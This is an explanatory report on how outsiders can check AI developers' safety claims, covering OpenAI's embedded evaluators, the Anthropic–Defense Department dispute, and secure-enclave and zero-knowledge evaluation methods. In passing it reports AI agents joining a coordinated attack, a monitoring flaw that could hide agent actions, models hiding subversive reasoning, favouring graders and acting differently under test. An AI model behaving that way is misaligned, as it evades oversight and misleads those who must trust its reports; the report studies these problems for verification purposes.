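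Apollo therefore needs the scores as well as the transcripts to test OpenAI's claim. According to UA.News, Apollo will receive both for relevant training runs, along with any reasoning the model wrote down, and will be able to question intermediate versions of the model. If subversive attempts scored no better than honest attempts at the same tasks, and later versions were no more inclined to subversion than earlier ones, that would support the claim. A single well-documented group of tasks would refute it if subversion earned higher scores on those tasks and became more common.

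In earlier related work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over users' instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds. This makes the first claim less likely to hold everywhere, although pleasing a grader is not in itself subversion.

Confirming the claim is much harder than refuting it. If Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen attempts and found no subversion, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000. A run of ten million attempts could still contain up to about 3,000 cases. Software can search every transcript, but it finds only what it was designed to recognise. A model might also have learned not to write down such plans, for instance because earlier training penalised it for doing so. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence for the claim unless the fourth claim, that subversive reasoning is detectable,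 also holds.

John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety organisation, has explained that without training records, outsiders can't tell whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of shutdown resistance (TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*). A model trained this way might pass the test and still resist shutdown in other situations.

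Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions, so Apollo's findings will provide little evidence about the runs left out. OpenAI can also withhold material for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable, which is a useful promise but will be hard to enforce. Records of a model misbehaving in training also show how OpenAI trains its models, so whoever decides to withhold them could sincerely cite intellectual property.

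OpenAI can remove some of the evidence from the published reports, and if it does, readers will have to trust Apollo's judgement without being able to check its reasoning.

Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a **company attestation**, a formal statement that the information is true. An attestation is still the company's word, the kind of evidence AAL-1 relies on. It is probably more reliable than a blog post, since a false formal statement could be damaging in a lawsuit like California's. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped a set of tasks because models were learning to disable their monitors. If she is right and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, readers may never learn what she said.

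Readers will at least know that something is missing, because Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to a point and explain how refusals and redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion whenever a company refuses access without adequate justification. Readers should be more cautious about drawing that conclusion, because they usually can't tell whether OpenAI was hiding misconduct or an ordinary trade secret.

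If Apollo reports that it found no sign that training rewarded subversion, readers can conclude that competent outsiders looked at the listed material and found none. An unfavourable report would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI would have reviewed it before publication and had a strong incentive to correct any mistakes in it.

### Six days with the Hugging Face records

Embedded evaluation has had one public trial on a serious incident. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

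Six days was very little time for the amount of material. METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one unauthorised message board. Three people working only on these for eight hours a day would have had about seven seconds for each item, and no time to review the agents' reasoning and actions.

The investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' reports were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents working together are trying to do.

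This problem arises in other cases too. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, note that agents produce more records than people can inspect and that the tools for reading them also need testing. People could read a random sample of the same transcripts and record how often the AI reviewers missed something. This would give an error rate, though only for the kinds of misbehaviour that people can spot.

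Even with these limits, the investigators learned a good deal, including that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But this was an easy test in one important respect, because they already knew that an attack had happened, roughly when, and which agents to examine. An evaluator looking for an incident that nobody has noticed would have none of that information.

METR and Redwood's separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, carried out in the same weeks, provides better evidence on that point. Their two researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's own devices. They found several flaws OpenAI had not known about, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to CNA.

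OpenAI received a 61-page report of this review, while the public got a broad summary. The two nonprofits couldn't independently say what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce have since obtained the right to explain how redactions affect their conclusions, so the terms improved between the summer and November.

### Approved interviews and no internal messages

Most criticism of the November pilots concerns what the evaluators will be unable to look for. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who helped find the agents' edits on the German wiki, told NPR that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes". She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff is important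 because it shows outsiders what they have overlooked.

An evaluator who has to ask for a document must already know or suspect that it exists. Messages between colleagues can reveal a problem that nobody thought to list, such as a disagreement over whether to report an incident. If OpenAI decides which employees an evaluator may meet, readers can't treat what those employees say as typical of the company. Brundage and colleagues include safety-related internal communications at AAL-3, so under their scheme the lack of Slack access is unsurprising in a first pilot. Without that access, however, the pilot can't support conclusions that require a higher level.

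Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company controls much of what evaluators will study and gives each one different terms. It argues that a truly independent investigation would allow neither. Different terms also make the results hard to compare. If Transluce found fewer problems than METR, readers could not tell whether that was because the models were better or because Transluce had worse access.

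OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

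Some of this reply is fair. Anthropic, which promised more, also says that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. AI companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and that risk will grow if the same few organisations work for every developer.

But OpenAI had earlier work to build on. Brundage and colleagues had published their levels ten months earlier. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard already sets minimum conditions for evaluations, including disclosure of conflicts of interest, and Transluce will use it to describe its terms. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), published in September, proposed organising the work around specific safety claims that evaluators could verify or falsify. The lack of a common standard explains why the terms vary, but not why evaluators need permission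 to speak to staff.

Outsiders will be able to check, at least in part, whether access increases, because Transluce has said it will report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. If the 2027 agreements still leave OpenAI in control of interviews and forbid publication about internal models, the company's argument that this is only a first phase will be much weaker.

### Employees as witnesses

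Employees can reveal what neither published documents nor scheduled audits would show. In 2023 OpenAI pledged at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Outsiders could not check how much it used for that purpose, but Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, later said it had not kept the promise. Sam Altman reaffirmed the pledge in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

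In July of the same year, three anonymous employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. One said the company "basically failed at the process". A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff (Ayag, in *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*). Readers could not tell which account was right, but an auditor with the test records could have compared the dates of the tests with the date of the decision to launch.

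Employees who speak out can lose money. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts had clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company take back stock options it had granted them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said the company removed these clauses because it wanted staff to feel comfortable raising concerns.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One was Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR's report includes no explanation from the company for the dismissals. The three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When the company announced the November pilots, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI says publicly that the pilots are a first phase and that access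 will grow.

The dismissals do not prove retaliation, since employers dismiss people for many reasons and often say nothing about individual cases. The three former employees may also have personal grounds for criticising OpenAI. But Korbak was well placed to know what the summer's evaluators could see, and his description of the November terms agrees with Transluce's. His claim about what the company secretly wants is harder to support because it concerns motives.

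The dismissals probably made OpenAI's remaining staff more cautious. An employee who sees a colleague lose his job after working closely with evaluators may tell them less, even if that work wasn't the reason for the dismissal. Evaluators would then hear fewer complaints but couldn't tell whether conditions had improved or staff had stopped talking.

Brundage and colleagues want employees to have protected channels for reporting what a company has withheld from auditors. At AAL-4 they would add rewards for revealing hidden computing power. Under Apollo's terms, by contrast, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches its evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem in confidence would therefore do better to go to a regulator or a journalist than to the evaluators.

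## Whether developers can check what governments promise them

Developers rely on governments' promises about secrecy, permitted uses and stable rules, but they have few ways to check whether governments keep those promises, because no company can send inspectors into a defence ministry.

### When keeping a promise stops paying

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can choose the best available plan, keep the same goals and still want to abandon the plan later. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. One of the paper's examples is patents. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

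Suppose a government asks a developer for a frank report on the weaknesses of an unreleased model, and promises to use it only to help fix them. The report is worth 10 to the government and 4 to the developer. Once the government has it, using it to prosecute the developer would give the government another 3 and leave the developer 9 worse off. The officials may have been sincere when they promised, but they now do better by breaking their word. A developer that foresees this submits nothing, and the government gets 0 instead of 10. The developer will submit the report only if it thinks the government is at least 56% likely to keep the promise.

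The government may keep its promise to avoid losing future reports. If each new model counts as one period in the formula for repeated cooperation, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps its promise as long as developers have at least about a 3% chance of discovering a breach. If the officials expect to leave office soon and their discount factor is 0.2, they break the promise even if discovery is certain. Developers would notice a prosecution, but they might not notice one agency passing the report to another.

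### Limits that Anthropic could not monitor

The fullest public record of a government's promise to an AI developer comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

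These restrictions were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them technically, read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. That is weak evidence that the department respected the limits, because Anthropic could not see most of the activity it might have objected to.

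In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day the department's negotiator,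 Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The department also had a verification problem, because it feared that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and political judgements into a future version of Claude. The department and its cloud providers tested every new model before using it, but such tests can't rule out all hidden behaviour. Anthropic could check even less of what worried it, because it could not observe the department's use of the model at all.

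### The terms OpenAI accepted

On 27 February, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department for classified work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims that this agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one of its kind, including Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified-use agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Many military and intelligence uses, with two prohibitions | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions |
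| Safeguards during use | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates, on cloud servers only |
| What the company can observe | No prompts and no direct view of use | What its filters and security-cleared staff see |
| What it takes on trust | Whether the department respects either prohibition | The purpose of a request, what happens to the output and how the department interprets the law |
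| Control after delivery | Cannot alter or shut down a model | Can change the filters or end the contract |

OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It is better placed to check than Anthropic was, but a filter mainly has access to the request and the answer. If an analyst asks a model to match names across two databases, the request may look the same whether the people are foreign suspects or Americans. The contract bans only intentional surveillance of Americans, and a prompt may not show what the user intends. OpenAI's cleared staff might learn more, but secrecy rules would presumably stop them from telling the public or most of their colleagues. In an internal memo leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though as the head of a rival he had an interest in saying so.

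The clause on weapons depends heavily on the department's own rules. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department could relax its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the two sides signed it, but the extracts it has published support this only in part. They include a date for one directive, on testing autonomous weapons, but none for the laws and policies that require human control. The unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

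The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI negotiated stricter terms after widespread criticism of the original wording. The additions forbid deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. Sam Altman also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service, but the two new clauses OpenAI quoted do not contain this assurance. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms, but it would first have to detect the breach.

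### How the dispute stands in court

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. Her court had already suspended the measures on 26 March, just over three weeks after the designation. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 without the suspension.

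The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second covers manipulation by "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, whatever Anthropic's intentions. The evidence included Claude's earlier refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin had given that incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic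 had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

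Until then, Lin's injunction blocks one designation, but the other stays in force for defence contracts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Neither ruling gives a developer a way to check how the military uses its model. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, so even a complete victory would protect Anthropic only from punishment for refusing new terms. The dispute may also make other developers less willing to complain about a suspected breach, because complaining could cost them far more than the contract is worth.

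### Testing agreements with governments

Testing agreements deal more with information than with how models are used. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not include the text of the agreements or describe any confidentiality terms. The British government published memoranda of understanding with both companies in 2025, but these are statements of intent without legal force. The public therefore knows that testing happens and sees some results, but any detailed promises about secrecy remain private.

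Neither institute is a regulator, so the more likely danger is that their findings reach an agency that is. American law gives developers some protection. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information when the public requests it, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. A developer cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to stop a disclosure it learns about in time. In Britain it could sue for breach of confidence. These protections mostly cover publication and help less if one part of a government legally shares a finding with another.

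A developer can rely less on such promises by keeping the model on its own servers and letting officials test it remotely. The weights then stay with the company, and its logs show what the testers did. But governments have secrets too, including test questions about biological or nuclear weapons, and may not want a company to record them, so they face the same trade-off between transparency and security that developers face when governments inspect them.

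A developer could give each agency a copy of a document with slightly different harmless details, which might identify the source of a leak. This would not reveal an official who acted on the document without leaking it. Such private use is a greater concern if the agency testing a model has other uses for the findings. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the NSA runs the voluntary testing under Trump's order of June 2026. The NSA is an intelligence agency and might want to exploit some of the software flaws that an AI model finds.

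### Promises that end with a president

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Presidents can issue such orders, and revoke those of their predecessors, without a vote in Congress.

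A new president with different goals revoked Biden's order, so this was not time inconsistency in Kydland and Prescott's sense. The effect may still be much the same for a developer deciding how far to rely on a policy. If each presidential election has a 50% chance of bringing in someone who would cancel the policy, a promise that must outlast two elections has a 25% chance of surviving. Any company that had reported under the order could not take the information back, although the revocation freed it from having to report more.

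The testing agreements fared better. They survived the change of president and the renaming of the institute, and CAISI was still testing OpenAI's products in 2025. Both sides evidently wanted to continue, which probably did more to preserve the agreements than their terms did.

These cases are few, almost all come from one country, and the same president was responsible for both the revocation and the supply chain designation, so they cannot show how often governments break their promises. They do show that a developer may have no way to observe whether a government keeps its word, and that official policy can change quickly. No public record establishes that the Defense Department violated Anthropic's limits or that either testing institute leaked a developer's secrets, but a developer might not have noticed if either had happened.

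### Why governments may need to change their minds

Voters elect new governments partly to change policy, and a president who could bind successors on AI would take some of that choice away. This argument is strongest for the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful uses. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work, and voters can't remove the company's executives. OpenAI similarly says its role is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it wants legislation on the most dangerous military uses.

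Governments can still make narrower promises that last. From 1972 to 1978, American law guaranteed that the government would protect trade secrets in pesticide makers' safety data. Congress then changed the law so that officials could use one company's data to assess a rival's product. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could do this but might owe compensation for using data that companies had submitted under the guarantee. The government owed nothing for data submitted in other years, and the Trade Secrets Act alone did not count as a guarantee. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held the government liable for damages after Congress overrode accounting terms that regulators had promised savings banks.

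Both rulings left Congress free to change its policy but made it costly when the change harmed those who had relied on a specific promise. In the earlier example, the government would keep its word if it expected to pay more than 3 in damages for breaking it. A non-binding memorandum probably gives a developer much less protection than the pesticide makers had, so developers have good reason to want confidentiality and limits on enforcement written into statute. Even a statute would be less secure in Britain, where a government with a parliamentary majority can usually change the law.

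To be compensated, a developer also has to discover the breach. A statute could require agencies to log every official who opens the developer's files and have an independent inspector check the logs. The developer would learn whether its information had gone to anyone outside the agreed group, without seeing the government's test questions or military plans.

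## Tests of methods for checking an AI model without revealing it

In the summer of 2026 two outside organisations tested one of Google's AI models with harmful requests, without showing Google the requests or receiving the model. An evaluator that tests a model through its developer's online service normally sends the developer its questions in readable form. If those questions end up in training data, later models will do well on the test even if they are no safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but these are among its most valuable secrets. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret.

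Each side may also suspect the other of tampering. A developer could submit an unusually cautious version of its model, and an evaluator could swap its questions after seeing the answers. A contract can forbid both, but neither side could easily tell if the other broke it.

### How a secure enclave works

The 2026 tests used a **secure enclave**, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

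Each chip also contains secret numbers set at the factory. It uses them to sign a message, called a **hardware attestation**, that lists a *hash* of each layer of software in the enclave. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its genuine chips, so anyone can check that one of them signed the message. An evaluator that builds the same software from its public source code should get the same hashes. If the hashes match, the enclave is running that software.

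This protects one customer from a dishonest cloud company. Two customers who distrust each other need more protection, because either might load code that copies the other's data out of the enclave. They could read each other's code first, but the code that runs a commercial model contains trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* lets each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding tables of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data anywhere. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading the hidden parts, because it knows they cannot leak the questions.

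### AVERI's test, step by step

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit headed by Miles Brundage, ran the first test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Google had already presented a successor in March, in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). AVERI drew the test questions from a reserve set, never processed by any model, of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

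The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Preparation.** The developer gathers its model's weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers its questions and test code. Each can give the other a mock version to work with.
2. **Starting the enclave.** One side starts it and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges. AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud machine with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU.
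3. **Attestation.** Each side asks the enclave for its signed message and compares the hashes with those it expects. The request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can reply with an old message.
4. **Upload.** Both sides send their files in encrypted form. The enclave's signed message contains an encryption key that it created when it started, so only that enclave can decrypt what they send.
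5. **Approval.** PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, shows each side the other's code with the secret parts blacked out. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. **Run and grading.** The model answers the questions inside the enclave. In this test only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them.
7. **Deletion.** The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, but nobody published a score for Gemini, according to MINT Research's newsletter. The technical report also omits the number of questions, the cost and the running time. Its figure of under 5% for the extra computing an enclave needs comes from NVIDIA's measurements in 2023 rather than from this test. Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing.

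Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest belong to other organisations that took part, so no outsider has assessed the test. AVERI took no payment for it, which removes one reason to favour the client. The public knows that the method ran, but the results for Gemini are unpublished. This is in tension with advice from a network of government evaluators that includes Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results.

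### What AVERI still had to trust

An enclave's guarantees hold as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against the customer. But in this test the cloud company was Google, the party that was not supposed to see the questions. Google also supplied the enclave's operating system, and its services signed and checked the attestation. The system's source code is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because the build uses private signing keys.

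The check on hidden code was also incomplete. AVERI could not inspect all of Gemini's code or confirm that it used only approved operations, because rewriting the code to use only open-source components would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation, although the check was meant to establish that Google's code could not copy the questions out of the enclave.

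Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The arrangement makes accidental leaks much less likely, and they are a large part of the problem it is meant to solve. But the statement is too strong if Google might cheat, which a rival government would have to assume.

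Whoever has physical access to the machine may also be able to attack the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, lists several known kinds of attack, including ones that make the processor misidentify where data is stored in memory. Later that year, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory, could extract attestation keys from Intel machines, which would let someone forge the signed message. On AMD machines, the device recovered signing keys used by software inside the enclave, but not the chip's own attestation key. A cloud company has the necessary access to its own machines, so it would be sensible to host the enclave with a company that neither side controls.

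### Singapore's test, and larger models

After AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

This test matters because a government body ran it. An enclave lets officials ask a model secret questions, such as those about nuclear weapons, without leaving the developer a record of them, while the developer keeps control of the model. Singapore's questions were presumably much less sensitive. Neither test's findings can be used to confirm the other's, because the tests used different questions and neither produced a public score.

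An earlier trial, in 2024, involved no real secrets. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The parties spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither the developer nor the evaluator owned the machine.

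Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, but much larger models can also run in enclaves. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on eight GPUs. It also attached tools that record what happens inside the model, which testing its answers alone cannot show. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed inspection by 33–38%, compared with about 7% for ordinary use of GLM-5.1. This is mainly because the tools force the processor to send instructions to the GPU one at a time, and each exchange has to cross an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves and so has an interest in good results. Even a 38% slowdown would be acceptable, though, if it let an auditor look inside a model that its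 developer will not hand over.

### Fixing the model before the test

An enclave can prove which code ran, but not, by itself, whose model the code ran on. AVERI could not see the weights Google uploaded, and the technical report describes no public fingerprint to compare them with. AVERI had to rely on Google's statement that they belonged to the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that customers used.

A *cryptographic commitment* can close part of this gap. Before the test, the developer computes a hash of the weights W together with a secret random number r, and publishes the result:

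c = hash(W, r)

The developer cannot later present a different model as the one it committed to, because finding another file with the same hash would take more computation than anyone could perform. The published hash also reveals nothing useful about the weights. The random number matters most when others could guess the secret. If an evaluator committed to a whole-number score from 0 to 100 by hashing it without a random number, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

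During the test, approved code inside the enclave recomputes the hash from the uploaded weights and includes it in the signed result. If this hash equals c, the test used the model the developer had committed to. The evaluator can commit to its questions in the same way, so a developer can check whether the evaluator changed them after a good result.

The evaluator also needs to record every model it tests. Trask and colleagues mention an AI company that privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, then published the best result. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta. Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors (the typical size of the random error in a score) too high. A public list of every commitment and its score would reveal the other 26 tests, which a commitment to the winning version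 alone would not.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement would be "I know weights W and a number r that match the published c, and this model, given this question, produces this answer." The evaluator checks the proof on an ordinary computer, so nobody has to trust the chip that ran the model or the company that owns it.

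It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows how it can work. An AI model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, v, and tests whether

A × (B × v) = C × v

If C is wrong, a column of random numbers drawn from a large enough range will almost certainly expose the error. With tables of 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B in the usual way takes a trillion multiplications, but the check takes about 300 million. Zero-knowledge systems perform similar random checks on numbers that stay hidden behind cryptographic commitments.

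Producing the proof takes most of the computing time. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, although the run itself would take a GPU a second or so. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) proved a run of the far smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than a system from 2024. At that rate of progress, better results may already be possible.

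Random sampling would reduce the time needed for proofs. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 24,000 answers would keep one machine busy for 250 days. Instead, the developer could first commit to all its answers, and the evaluator could then choose 60 at random and demand proofs only for those, which would take 15 hours. If the developer had forged 5% of the answers, the sample would include at least one forgery about 95% of the time.

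Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the model from the evaluator but not the questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them to produce the proof. They therefore suit public tests of secret models, and an evaluator with secret questions still needs something like an enclave. Methods that compute on encrypted data could in principle hide both the model and the questions, but they are even slower for large models.

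### Four questions about one score

Suppose a developer announces that its model complied with only 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 2% (invented figures). A government needs answers to four questions before relying on this number.

*Did the test run as agreed?* The test code might have cut every answer off after 50 words, before the dangerous instructions began. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes how the same Llama model got conflicting results on a well-known benchmark because testers had used different code. The two sides can settle this question by approving the code and having an enclave attest that it ran, as long as the attestation covers everything that could affect the result. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) stresses that developers must never trust data that the enclave has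 not measured, meaning data not included in the hash. For example, an unhashed settings file could change the test while the attestation still looked correct.

The developer might have submitted a different model for testing than the one it declared, such as a version that refuses almost everything. A cryptographic commitment to the declared model, combined with an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof, would expose the substitution.

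A test result may not apply to the model now in use. A month after the test, the developer might update the model so that it refuses fewer harmless requests, and the new version might comply with 8% of harmful ones. Similarly, in April 2025 Meta advertised the Chatbot Arena ranking of a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation but released a different version. One remedy is to serve customers from an enclave too, as WhatsApp does for its AI features, and to attest the hash of the weights in each session. The hash should also cover the filters and standing instructions around the model, because changing those can make a product less safe even if the weights stay the same.

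If the model that serves customers does not run in an enclave, outsiders can compare its answers with those of the model that was tested. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by the weights Meta had published. They could make this comparison because anyone can download those weights. For a secret model, the evaluator would need reference answers from the original test, and the comparison might miss a small but dangerous change.

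No cryptographic method can show whether the score measures safety. The 1,000 requests might all be blunt and in English, while real attackers disguise theirs, and the model might comply with 40% of disguised requests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and The Information reports that this problem is growing as models become more capable.

| Method | Run as agreed? | Declared model? | Model now in use? | Measures safety? |
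|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved code in an attested enclave | Yes, if the chip and software are sound | Only with a commitment | Only if the enclave also serves customers | No |
| Commitment to the weights | No | Fixes which model the developer declared | Provides a hash to compare | No |
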